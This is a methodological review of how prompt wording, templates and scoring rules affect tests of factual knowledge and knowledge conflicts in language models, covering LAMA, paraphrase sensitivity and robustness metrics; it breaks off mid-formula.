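# Sensitivity of Hand-Written Probing Prompts to Wording, and the Limits of Case-by-Case Prompt Design in Testing Knowledge Use in Language Models

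## What a probing prompt is and what it is meant to measure

A probing prompt is a short text that a researcher gives to a language model to find out whether the model holds or uses a particular piece of knowledge. A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict words from the words around them. In the process it also learns facts, which are stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can't look up a fact in the weights as they would in a database, so they enter a prompt such as "The capital of Poland is" and see whether the model continues with "Warsaw".

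Memorised knowledge, which most papers call parametric knowledge, is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights. Contextual knowledge is information that the prompt supplies, such as a news article pasted above the question. A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt contains a statement that contradicts the memorised knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) distinguishes this from intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory versions of a fact in the training data can make a model's answers unstable even when the prompt supplies no contextual knowledge.

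### Facts, templates and answers

Most tests of factual knowledge begin with a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Poland, capital, Warsaw. The test designer turns triples into prompts by writing a template, a sentence with a gap for the subject, and reusing it for every fact with that relation. For example, the template "The capital of [X] is" gives one prompt for each country.

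A prompt can have a gap for the answer in the middle, or it can stop where the answer should begin. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of prompting methods, calls the first a cloze prompt ("Barack Obama is a ___ by profession") and the second a prefix prompt. The question form, "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", is also a prefix prompt. The choice depends partly on the model. BERT, the Google model used in much of the early work, learned by filling in hidden words and can handle a gap anywhere, while GPT-style models write from left to right and need the answer at the end.

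A model's raw output is a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could fill the next position. Researchers have two common ways of getting from there to an answer. In greedy decoding, the computer takes the most probable token, adds it to the text, and repeats. If "Warsaw" is the likeliest token after "The capital of Poland is", the answer is Warsaw. In log-likelihood scoring, the researcher draws up a list of candidates, say Warsaw and London, and computes how probable the model makes each exact string. For a prompt q and a candidate a made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ:

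log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The model's answer is the candidate with the highest total. These logarithms are negative, and a value closer to zero means a more likely answer. For example, −1.06 corresponds to a probability of about 35%, and −2.21 to about 11%.

Greedy decoding and log-likelihood scoring can disagree. Suppose a model is naming a city and gives "New" a probability of 0.4 as the first token and "Paris" 0.3, and after "New" it splits evenly between "York" and "Delhi". Greedy decoding picks "New" and ends with a city whose full name had a probability of 0.2, although Paris had 0.3. This is one reason Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, distrust any single generated answer as evidence of what a model knows. Log-likelihood scoring, in turn, cannot select an answer that is not on its list of candidates.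 According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators mostly use log-likelihood scoring on models that have only been pretrained, and compare generated text with the correct answer for models further trained to follow instructions.

### Holding a fact, producing it and relying on it

People who say that a model "knows" a fact may mean that its weights contain the fact, that it produces the fact when asked, or that it relies on the fact even when the prompt contradicts it. Published tests often fail to distinguish these meanings, although in practice a model can meet one without meeting the others.

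In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure the gap between holding a fact and producing it. A fact counted as held if the model got it right more than half the time on at least one of two tasks that reproduced the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer. It counted as known only if the model got it right more than half the time on each of four ordinary questions, two asking for the object (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two asking for the subject (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, held 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since passing one of two tasks is much easier than passing all four questions. But both tests used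 the same facts and models, and a benchmark made only of the ordinary questions would have recorded those failures as missing knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal states, then compared its rankings with those based on the model's output probabilities. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, the classifier ranked answers better by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, a survey by Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023), describes a standing objection to such classifiers, which is that the classifier may have learned the task itself, so its success doesn't prove what knowledge the model holds. Gekhman and colleagues trained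 theirs on a separate set of questions, which weakens the objection but doesn't fully remove it.

### LAMA and the lower bound

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the usual starting point for this kind of testing. Its largest part has about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, taken from Wikidata, a public database of triples. The researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation and kept only facts whose object is a single token. They had every model rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens and counted a fact as known if the right token came first.

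BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models tested, scored 32.3% on the Wikidata facts. A prediction counted as correct only if the model ranked the right answer first. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct answer, second, which counted as a miss even though the two had the same log probability to one decimal place.

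Petroni and colleagues had found that, for some relations, other templates did better or worse than the ones they used, and they argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared this to a conventional knowledge base, which can be queried by only one name per relation. If it stores "works-for", a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing. The analogy is a bit generous, because a database comes with a list of its relation names, so using the wrong one is the user's mistake, whereas BERT has no such list.

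In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave a better reason. A model may have seen a fact in a sentence very different from the template, such as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" rather than "Barack Obama was born in", and the template may then fail to elicit it. Their example is DirectX, Microsoft's software for games and graphics. After "DirectX is developed by", BERT's first choice was Intel, with a log probability of −1.06, and Microsoft was second at −2.21. After "DirectX is created by", Microsoft was first at −2.23 and Intel had dropped to −2.30. Microsoft's probability hardly changed, so the answer became correct only because Intel's fell.

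A correct answer shows that some prompt can draw the fact out of the model, while a wrong answer shows only that this prompt did not. If a researcher tries more templates and credits the model with a fact whenever any of them works, the number of credited facts can rise but never fall. A score from one template is therefore only a lower bound on how many facts prompts can draw out.

However, the argument rests on the weak premise that a model gives right answers because it knows them. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, showed that BERT could often guess the answer from the name alone. Asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, it answered French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, it answered Italian. Some LAMA questions contain their own answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. When Poerner and colleagues removed the questions with helpful names,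 the score of BERT-base, the smaller model, fell from 29.2% to 20.2% on LAMA's two sets of encyclopedic facts. Guessing can also work without using the subject at all. Jiang and colleagues calculated that always giving a relation's most common object would score 22.0% on the Wikidata facts. A LAMA score is a lower bound on how many correct answers some set of prompts could get from the model, but it can overestimate or underestimate how many facts the model stores.

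The later *Task Matters* (2025) sets a stricter condition, crediting a model with a piece of knowledge only if greedy decoding gives the same answer under every variation of the prompt. It describes the result as a conservative lower bound. This condition screens out answers that depend on a lucky wording, but it is less effective against guesses based on names, because a French-looking name suggests the same answer in every template.

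### Prompts that contradict the model's memory

To find out whether a model relies on a fact, researchers put a false statement in front of the question. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used a form that others have since copied:

"The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"

Yu and colleagues paired every country on their list with every other country's capital, which made 62,992 prompts. They let each model write a sentence and searched it for the two cities. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, Warsaw is the memorised answer, and researchers take it as evidence that the model relied on its weights. London is the in-context answer, which they take to mean that the supplied statement overrode the memory. Any other answer, such as Kraków, fits neither reading. The models named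 one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time.

The prompt doesn't indicate which answer is wanted, and Yu and colleagues themselves call the task ambiguous. "Warsaw" is right if this is a geography quiz and "London" if it is a reading exercise. A grounding instruction, which tells the model to answer only from the supplied text, would resolve the ambiguity, but this prompt has none. Researchers also disagree on a general rule. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, argue that a model should always follow relevant context, because its weights stay fixed as the world changes. Yu and colleagues point to the opposite case, in which someone has planted false text in a prompt to mislead the model.

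The usual summary figure is the memorisation rate, the share of conflict prompts on which the model gives the memorised answer. This rate depends on the denominator, which needs to be stated. If 100 prompts produce 50 memorised answers, 30 in-context answers and 20 others, the memorisation rate is 50% over all prompts but 62.5% over those that produced one of the two expected cities. Log-likelihood scoring with two candidates assigns every prompt to one of the two cities, so the two rates are always equal. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, scored the Poland prompt and its relatives both ways on 31 models. The two methods agreed closely on the rate of memorised answers (a correlation of about 0.98) and less well on in-context answers (0.73), mainly because greedy decoding sometimes produced a third answer.

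A low memorisation rate can also mean either that the model followed the prompt over a fact it had memorised or that it could not recall the fact in the first place. Fouilhé and colleagues checked by asking for the same facts without the false statement in front. On book authors, the GPT-2 models and all but the largest models in the Pythia family recalled 0% of the facts, so their near-zero memorisation rates on that relation don't show how readily they follow a prompt over memory. For capitals and official languages, models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85%, so for most of these facts the false statement did contradict something the model could recall.

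This check has become a standard part of the design. Shaier and colleagues define known knowledge as the questions a model answers correctly without context. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) describes a similar filter, which collects each model's answers without any document and then keeps only the questions where the document contradicts the answer. Of 12,836 questions from one dataset, 6,916 remained for Llama2-7B and 4,996 for Mixtral-8x7B, so the two models were tested on different sets of questions. The question used for filtering is itself a probing prompt, so its wording helps determine which facts enter the conflict test.

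The basic layout has hardly changed since. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) still compares a bare question with the same question placed under a false passage. On one dataset it adds two controls, the true passage and an unrelated one. The unrelated passage helps separate the effect of a contradiction from the effect of any extra text in the prompt.

### What goes into a score

Every score from such a test depends on the model, the facts, the wording and the scoring rule. With the same scoring rule and style of template, BERT-large scored 74.5% on LAMA relations that pair each subject with one object, such as capitals, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama3-8B scored 17.2% on one set of facts when only the top answer counted, and 57.9% when the right answer could be anywhere in the top five. Even changing the name used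 for the subject can change the answer. In an example from Cao and colleagues, BERT gives Washington as the capital of "the U.S." and Chicago as the capital of "America".

Anyone who tests with only one wording attributes all of this to the model. Giving every model the same template does not solve the problem, because a template can suit one model better than another. On LAMA's hand-written templates, BERT-large led BERT-base by 1.2 percentage points. When Jiang and colleagues replaced these with the best templates they could find automatically, still one per relation, the lead grew to 5.3 points. Sometimes rewording makes no overall difference, and Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons. Someone who has tried only one wording cannot tell whether it affected their results.

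## How the words of a single prompt change the answer

Even for a one-line probing prompt, the writer has to decide what kind of answer to invite, how much to explain, how to structure the sentence, which way round to ask the question and what tone to take. Each of these choices can change the model's answer, even when the fact being tested stays the same.

### Unclear answer types

"Napoleon passed away in" has two good continuations, the place (Longwood, on Saint Helena) and the year (1821). If the test lists Longwood as the correct object, a model that answers 1821 gets no credit, although the answer is true. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* when they turned fact triples into prompts. For each relation, they hand-wrote a short description of the kind of object they wanted and one worked example, and added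 both to each query. They also hoped this would keep the models from continuing past the answer, as in "Amazon is headquartered in the city of Seattle where Starbucks is also headquartered".

An example in a prompt can be ambiguous. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that pairs products with their makers: "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so the second pair could mean "product and maker" or "product and country". For the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model answered "America", but the researchers wanted "Dodge".

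### Missing instructions and answer options

An underspecified prompt leaves out the task or the allowed answers. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that such prompts cause much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, sorting news by topic, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. For film reviews, one minimal prompt gave the review and then "All in all, the film was", while the instruction prompts asked for the sentiment and listed the two allowed labels, "negative" and "positive".

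They ran both sets on three Llama models, each in a pretrained version and a version further trained to follow instructions. These are the results for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers took the most probable allowed label as its answer:

| Task | Minimal prompts: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Instruction prompts: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
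| MMLU | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| News topics | 70.4% (5.3) | 62.9% (5.0) |

MMLU is the closest of the three to a test of knowledge, and the differences between wordings almost disappeared on it once the prompt asked for a letter. Most of the earlier spread came from a few bad prompts. Pecher and colleagues split the minimal prompts by how much probability the model gave to the answer letters. The averages they report imply that seven prompts scored 52.7% and the other three 22.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

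Instructions do not always help, and on the news task they lowered accuracy in all three pretrained models. Giving two worked examples per topic helped much more, raising Llama-3.1's score with minimal prompts from 70.4% to 88.6%. An instruction prompt that lists "negative" and "positive" also makes those words more likely simply by containing them, so comparing prompts with and without instructions does not isolate the effect of the instruction itself.

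Pecher and colleagues also claim that the models can solve the task internally whatever the prompt, and fail only when they produce the output. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on the internal states of each layer, the successive stages through which a model processes text. With both kinds of prompt, the classifier did well on the middle layers, peaked around layer 20 and then fell to roughly chance level. (Llama-2 was an exception, with a much earlier drop.)

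The middle layers therefore contain information about the right answer. The fall in the classifier's accuracy at the end is weaker evidence that the information is missing there, because a model computes its output from its last layer. Llama-3.1 judged 85% of film reviews correctly with instruction prompts, so its last layer must have held information that the classifier missed.

### Sentence structure and added detail

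Test designers in the BERT period often tried to help the model by adding detail to the sentence. Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, using 34 million prompts built from LAMA facts. They added the type of the subject, the object, or both, either in a clause ("Paris is a city and is the capital of ___") or as an appositive, a noun phrase placed beside another to describe it ("The city Paris is the capital of ___").

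On the Wikidata facts, BERT-base scored 27.9% with the plain sentence. Adding the object's type in a clause raised this to 36.5%, while adding it as an appositive lowered it to 26.3%. The form mattered less when the subject's type was added. BERT-base scored 33.6% with the clause and 32.1% with the appositive. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 6,105 facts right with the plain sentence. It got 80% of these right with all three clause versions, but only 54% with all three appositive versions.

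The gains over the plain sentence are overstated because, for each fact, the researchers chose the type description that made the correct answer most probable, which requires knowing the answer. The comparison between clauses and appositives is sounder because both had this advantage. The best form also suits only models like BERT. In "Paris is the capital of ___, which is a country", the type description comes after the gap, so a GPT-style model has to answer before reading it. Despite these limits, the results show that adding a true and apparently harmless detail can make a model miss facts it got right without that detail, which matters for test design.

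### Answers that come from the template

A template can make some objects likely even when the prompt doesn't include a subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* by hiding the subject from BERT-large, so that the prompt read "___ was born in ___". They compared BERT's predictions for the second gap with those it made when the prompt included the subjects. The correlation between the two was above 0.6 in more than half of the 41 relations.

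They also built a second dataset with the same relations, in which every object of a relation was the answer equally often. The five most common answers to each relation covered 7.8% of these facts on average, but BERT's five most common predictions covered 52.2%. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5%. Some of this drop may have occurred because a dataset that gives rare objects equal weight probably contains harder facts, but that would not explain why BERT kept giving the same few answers.

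Template bias makes it risky to choose templates by their scores. For the relation "work location", the handwritten template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, although it describes birthplace. The second template came from the automatic search by Jiang and colleagues, which raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%. They took the higher accuracy as a tighter lower bound on the model's knowledge. Cao and colleagues found that templates scored better when the model's predictions without a subject were closer to the dataset's distribution of answers, so at least part of the increase probably came from better guessing.

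*Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (2021) reports that predictions for medical facts also clustered on a few objects, such as "headache" and "pain". According to *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024), this clustering is less common when each subject has its own sentence instead of a shared template. However, individual sentences take far more work to write, and they make it harder to tell whether a difference in results between two facts comes from the facts or the sentences.

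### Asking for the larger or the smaller

"Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and "Which river is shorter?" depend on the same two lengths, so a model that can answer one should be able to answer the other. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on such comparisons across ten attributes, such as building height and city population. Three templates asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, and every pair appeared in both orders.

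Accuracy tended to be lower when the question asked for the smaller item. The gap shrank as model size increased and was negligible for Qwen3-32B, one of the largest models tested. Fame may partly explain the gap. Models did better when the larger item was also the better known, which suggests that they sometimes just pick the more famous item. Since famous mountains and cities tend to be large, this would make models more accurate when asked for the larger item and less accurate when asked for the smaller one.

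The order of the two names had a stronger effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the more favorable position. By contrast, changing the template usually didn't change the answer if the direction of the question stayed the same.

Lehmann and colleagues also asked each model for the numbers themselves. Ranking the items by those numbers gave more correct answers than the models' direct comparisons did, so many of the errors did not come from missing knowledge. Asking a model for the lengths of rivers is a better test of whether it has learned them than asking which river is longer.

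### When two wordings are equivalent

Two wordings are equivalent if they ask for the same thing. A question with "longer" and one with "shorter" are not equivalent, even though the same facts settle both. Other cases are harder to judge. Linzbach and colleagues treat their clauses and appositives as paraphrases with the same content, but also suggest that appositives may do worse because they imply that content instead of asserting it. If so, the two forms do not mean quite the same thing to a careful reader.

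Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote sets of prompts that they describe as semantically equivalent. One set varied the verb in "Do you find this movie review positive?" and included "Must you find this movie review positive?", which sounds like a complaint to most English speakers. On one dataset of film reviews, the "must" prompt gave LLaMA 30B its lowest accuracy of the seven variants (75.5%, against 86.0% for "would") and OPT 30B its highest (82.9%). It's not obvious that a model should treat these questions alike, so the gap for LLaMA is poor evidence that the model is unreliable.

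The same doubt applies to knowledge-conflict tests. A researcher might vary "The capital of Poland is London" by writing "Of course, the capital of Poland is London" or "I learned that the capital of Poland is London". These changes alter the evidence even though the question that follows stays the same. "Of course" presents the statement as common knowledge, which may make a reader trust it more or, since it is plainly false, suspect a joke. "I learned that" attributes it to a speaker who apparently just found it out and could be mistaken. A cooperative reader would consider these hints when deciding whether to answer London or Warsaw.

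*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that a prompt both specifies a task and influences which task the model infers. If adding "Of course" changes the memorisation rate, the model may be responding sensibly to a different message. Two wordings of a recall question usually need only have the same correct answer, but in a conflict test they should also give the reader the same reason to believe the supplied statement. Researchers interested in tone can still vary it, but should report it as a separate condition, not as random variation in wording.

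### Simple and familiar phrasing

Leidinger and colleagues tested the effect of wording with 550 prompts, five models and six datasets, changing one feature at a time, such as the tense, the mood or a single noun. They measured how familiar a prompt was by its perplexity, which is low when the model can easily predict the text. Accuracy did not generally correlate with perplexity, or with the prompt's length, the frequency of its words or their ambiguity. These results cast doubt on the common explanation that models do best with simple phrasing that appeared often in their training data. They also contradicted an earlier study by Gonen and colleagues, which found that prompts with lower perplexity worked better.

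Even within a single task, the best word depended on the dataset. Of five synonyms tested with the small OPT 1.3B model, asking about a movie "evaluation" gave the highest accuracy on one collection of film reviews (89.9%) and the lowest on another (52.3%, close to chance). The ordinary word "review" ranked second on the first collection and fourth on the second.

These models are old, and they were tested on sentiment, inference and question answering, not on recalling fact triples. Familiar wording may still help in particular cases, but the results rule out simplicity as a general guide. A designer can't assume that the most natural-sounding prompt draws out the most knowledge.

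### What happens inside the model

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests that equivalent questions may set off different retrieval paths inside a model, but offers this as a likely but untested explanation. Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence from attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They translated the outputs of certain heads into words and found that some described the task, such as "cities" for "The capital city of Japan is", while others gave the answer, "Tokyo".

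In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts that stated the task and prompts that only gave examples shared 73% of these task-describing heads on average. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly. The researchers took the heads' average activity under successful prompts, amplified it, and inserted it into the model as it processed failing prompts. This corrected some of the answers. In the ambiguous Hwasong-6 example, the heads for "country" became more active and those for "producer" less active.

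On this account, the model may hold the fact but fail to retrieve it because the wording gives too weak a signal of what to look up. That would help explain why unclear answer types and missing instructions hurt performance so much. But the explanation is only partial. These heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, and most of the tasks were simple enough to describe in a single word.

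Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach the problem mathematically. Suppose two wordings produce the internal states h₀ and h₁ at some layer, and y is the correct answer. If the states are close together, then approximately:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The left side is the change in the answer's log probability. On the right, the first term measures how much that log probability changes with small changes in the state, and the second is the distance between the two states. If either term were close to zero, rewording the prompt could hardly change the log probability. In Llama3.2-3B, however, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier pulls pictures of the same kind together.

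That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A high upper bound allows a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one. The distances also aren't adjusted for the size of the states, which generally grows from layer to layer, so two states can end up farther apart even if the angle between them doesn't grow. Liu and Chu also forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This result was close to guaranteed, because making the states equal removes most of what distinguishes the two prompts.

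Their other measurements are more useful to a test designer. They ran 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and measured how much of the variation in the correct answer's raw score came from the template and how much from the question. In nine of the 11 models, more came from the template. Among the kinds of edits they compared, typing errors moved Qwen1.5-4B's internal state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms.

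There may be no single mechanism by which wording changes the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated tokens and the right answer was 10. Five wordings of the instruction produced the answers 14, 8, 8, 10 and 10. The state entering a late layer encoded 10 both for the wording that produced 14 and for one that produced 10.

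### Checking a single prompt

A designer can catch many of these problems before running a full test:

1. Cover the expected answer and list every kind of answer that would fit. "Napoleon passed away in" allows a place or a year, while "The year in which Napoleon died was" allows only a year. Any worked example should fit just one relation.
2. State the task and, if the answers come from a fixed list, give the list. Then look at the model's most probable next tokens. If none of them is the right kind of answer, the prompt has not made the task clear. Pecher and colleagues found that prompts which gave the allowed labels more probability also tended to be more accurate, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.76 depending on the model.
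3. Look for leaked answers. Tighidet and colleagues removed facts whose subject and object were spelled alike, such as Princeton University Press and Princeton. A spelling check won't catch a French-sounding name that gives away a native language. It also helps to run the template with "someone" or "something" in place of the subject. If the expected answer still comes first, getting it right with the real subject proves little.
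4. Take out "of course", "surely", "I learned that" and similar phrases, unless the test is about tone.

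## Measuring how much the wording matters

A prompt that passes these checks is one of many that would. To measure how much a score depends on which one is used, a researcher asks the same questions in several equivalent wordings and compares the answers. There are many ways to quantify the comparison, and the choice of method can make the same model look steady or erratic.

### The basic measures

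Suppose a test has n questions in k wordings each. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 if it doesn't. These are the results of an invented test with five questions and five wordings:

| Question | Original wording | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
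| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Write mᵢ for the majority result on question i (1 if the model was right in more than half of the wordings), Aⱼ for the accuracy of wording j over all questions, and Ā for the average of the Aⱼ. The usual measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ₁ | 40% |
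| Mean accuracy | (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ | 44% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | (1/n) Σᵢ mᵢ | 40% |
| At-least-one accuracy | (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢⱼ | 80% |
| All-wordings accuracy | (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ xᵢⱼ | 20% |
| Mismatch rate | share of questions with xᵢ₁ ≠ mᵢ | 40% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | of the questions with xᵢ₁ = 1, the share with mᵢ = 0 | 50% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | of the questions with xᵢ₁ = 0, the share with mᵢ = 1 | 33% |
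| Mixed-result rate | share of questions with both a 1 and a 0 | 60% |
| Spread | maxⱼ Aⱼ − minⱼ Aⱼ | 20 points |
| Standard deviation across wordings | √[Σⱼ (Aⱼ − Ā)² / (k − 1)] | 8.9 points |

All but the last two measures follow the definitions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. As in that paper, the majority vote includes the answer to the original wording, which makes a mismatch slightly less likely. The same formulas work in a knowledge-conflict test if the memorised answer is scored as 1, and mean accuracy then becomes the memorisation rate over all prompts.

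### How a steady average conceals changed answers

Original accuracy and majority-vote accuracy are both 40% in the example, but they credit the model with different questions. The original wording gets Q1 and Q2 right, and the majority vote gets Q1 and Q3. When every answer is simply right or wrong:

change in accuracy = share of questions gained − share lost

mismatch rate = share of questions gained + share lost

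Here the model gains one question in five and loses one in five, so accuracy changes by 0 and the mismatch rate is 40%.

The same thing happens with real models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote, with a mismatch rate of 23.1%. Mismatches can include switches between a wrong answer and no answer, however, because the researchers sorted answers to factual questions into "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and counted any change of label. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the same model scored 1.1% on the original wordings and 0.6% by majority vote, with a mismatch rate of 21.8%. Given those scores, at most 1.7% of the questions can have moved into or out of "correct", so nearly all the mismatches must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. That difference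 may matter a lot to a user, but it doesn't show that the model knows a fact in one wording and not in another.

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure disagreement with an index called PromptSensiScore. For each question, they compute the share of pairs of wordings in which one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one, then average this share over the questions. The five questions above give 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the index is 0.32, meaning that two randomly chosen wordings of a randomly chosen question disagree 32% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a value below 0.1 as robust. A model that gets everything wrong also scores 0, so the index should be reported with accuracy.

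Measures based on correctness treat a question as stable if the model gets every wording wrong, even if it gives a different wrong answer each time. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilities instead. It takes the model's answer to one wording, swaps in another wording, and computes the change in the answer's log probability, divided by the answer's length in tokens. The POSIX score is the average size of this change over all pairs of wordings and all questions.

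The DirectX example from Jiang and colleagues shows how POSIX works. Replacing "developed by" with "created by" changed the log probability of Intel, the model's answer to "developed by", by 1.24. The reverse change shifted the log probability of Microsoft by 0.02. The index for this pair is the average, 0.63. POSIX can detect a loss of confidence before the answer itself changes, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and does not measure whether the answers are correct.

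### Luck and the number of wordings

At-least-one accuracy follows the same reasoning as LAMA's lower bound, but it rises with each added wording partly by chance. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently for each of five wordings, has a 76% chance of getting at least one right (1 − (3/4)⁵).

*Same Question, Different Answers* defends its measure by arguing that guessing hardly matters when a model writes its own answer, because thousands of city names could follow a question about the capital of France. This is true of blind guesses, but guesses in factual tests are often well informed, as they were on LAMA. If a model can narrow an actor's native language to five candidates and picks one at random for each of five wordings, it has a 67% chance of naming the right one at least once.

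All-wordings accuracy has the opposite bias. Random guesses among four options are right five times in a row only 0.1% of the time, but each extra wording gives a model that knows the fact another chance to answer incorrectly. If the model has a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it gets all five wordings right 77% of the time and all 20 right only 36% of the time.

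These measures and the mixed-result rate therefore mean little unless the number of wordings is also reported. Comparing models requires the same number of wordings for each model, and ideally each question would have the same number too. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the number varied between questions because filters discarded paraphrases that might have changed the meaning. A model therefore had more chances to give at least one right or one wrong answer on questions that were easy to paraphrase.

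### Spread and standard deviation

Spread is the most common measure for templates. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) defines it as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy over a set of prompt formats. It is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of templates. That study ran 500 formats on each of 30 tasks and found a median standard deviation of about 4 points. If accuracies follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, the expected spread is about 12 points over ten templates and 20 points over 100. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends reporting spread wherever prompt format isn't tightly controlled, but it calculates spread from only four variants, so its figures aren't comparable with those from a study that tried hundreds.

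The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, but it can mislead when the accuracies don't follow a bell curve, which is why *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) gives standard deviations only in an appendix. Among the ten minimal MMLU prompts of Pecher and colleagues, for example, three bad ones caused most of the variation. A plot of all ten accuracies would have made this obvious.

Which summary to quote depends on what the score is for. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, recommend the maximum over templates for a developer who will build one fixed template into a product, and the mean for a general description of a model. They also propose a combined score:

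combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − mean)]

In the five-question example, the combined score is 0.60 × 0.84, or about 0.50. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B reached 74% with its best template but averaged 17% across templates, which gives a combined score of 0.32. For a knowledge test, it's better to report the maximum and the mean separately, because the combined score can't be read as a share of facts. The maximum should also be measured on a fresh set of questions, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise, since the best template on one sample may have done better partly by luck.

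### How many wordings are enough

A test designer usually wants a result that holds for other reasonable templates and other facts of the same kind. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, addresses this problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on its use with language models, treats prompts as a random sample from all the prompts the researcher would find equally acceptable.

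Suppose k templates are shared by n facts, so that every fact appears in every template. Each result then has four parts:

xᵢⱼ = μ + fᵢ + wⱼ + dᵢⱼ

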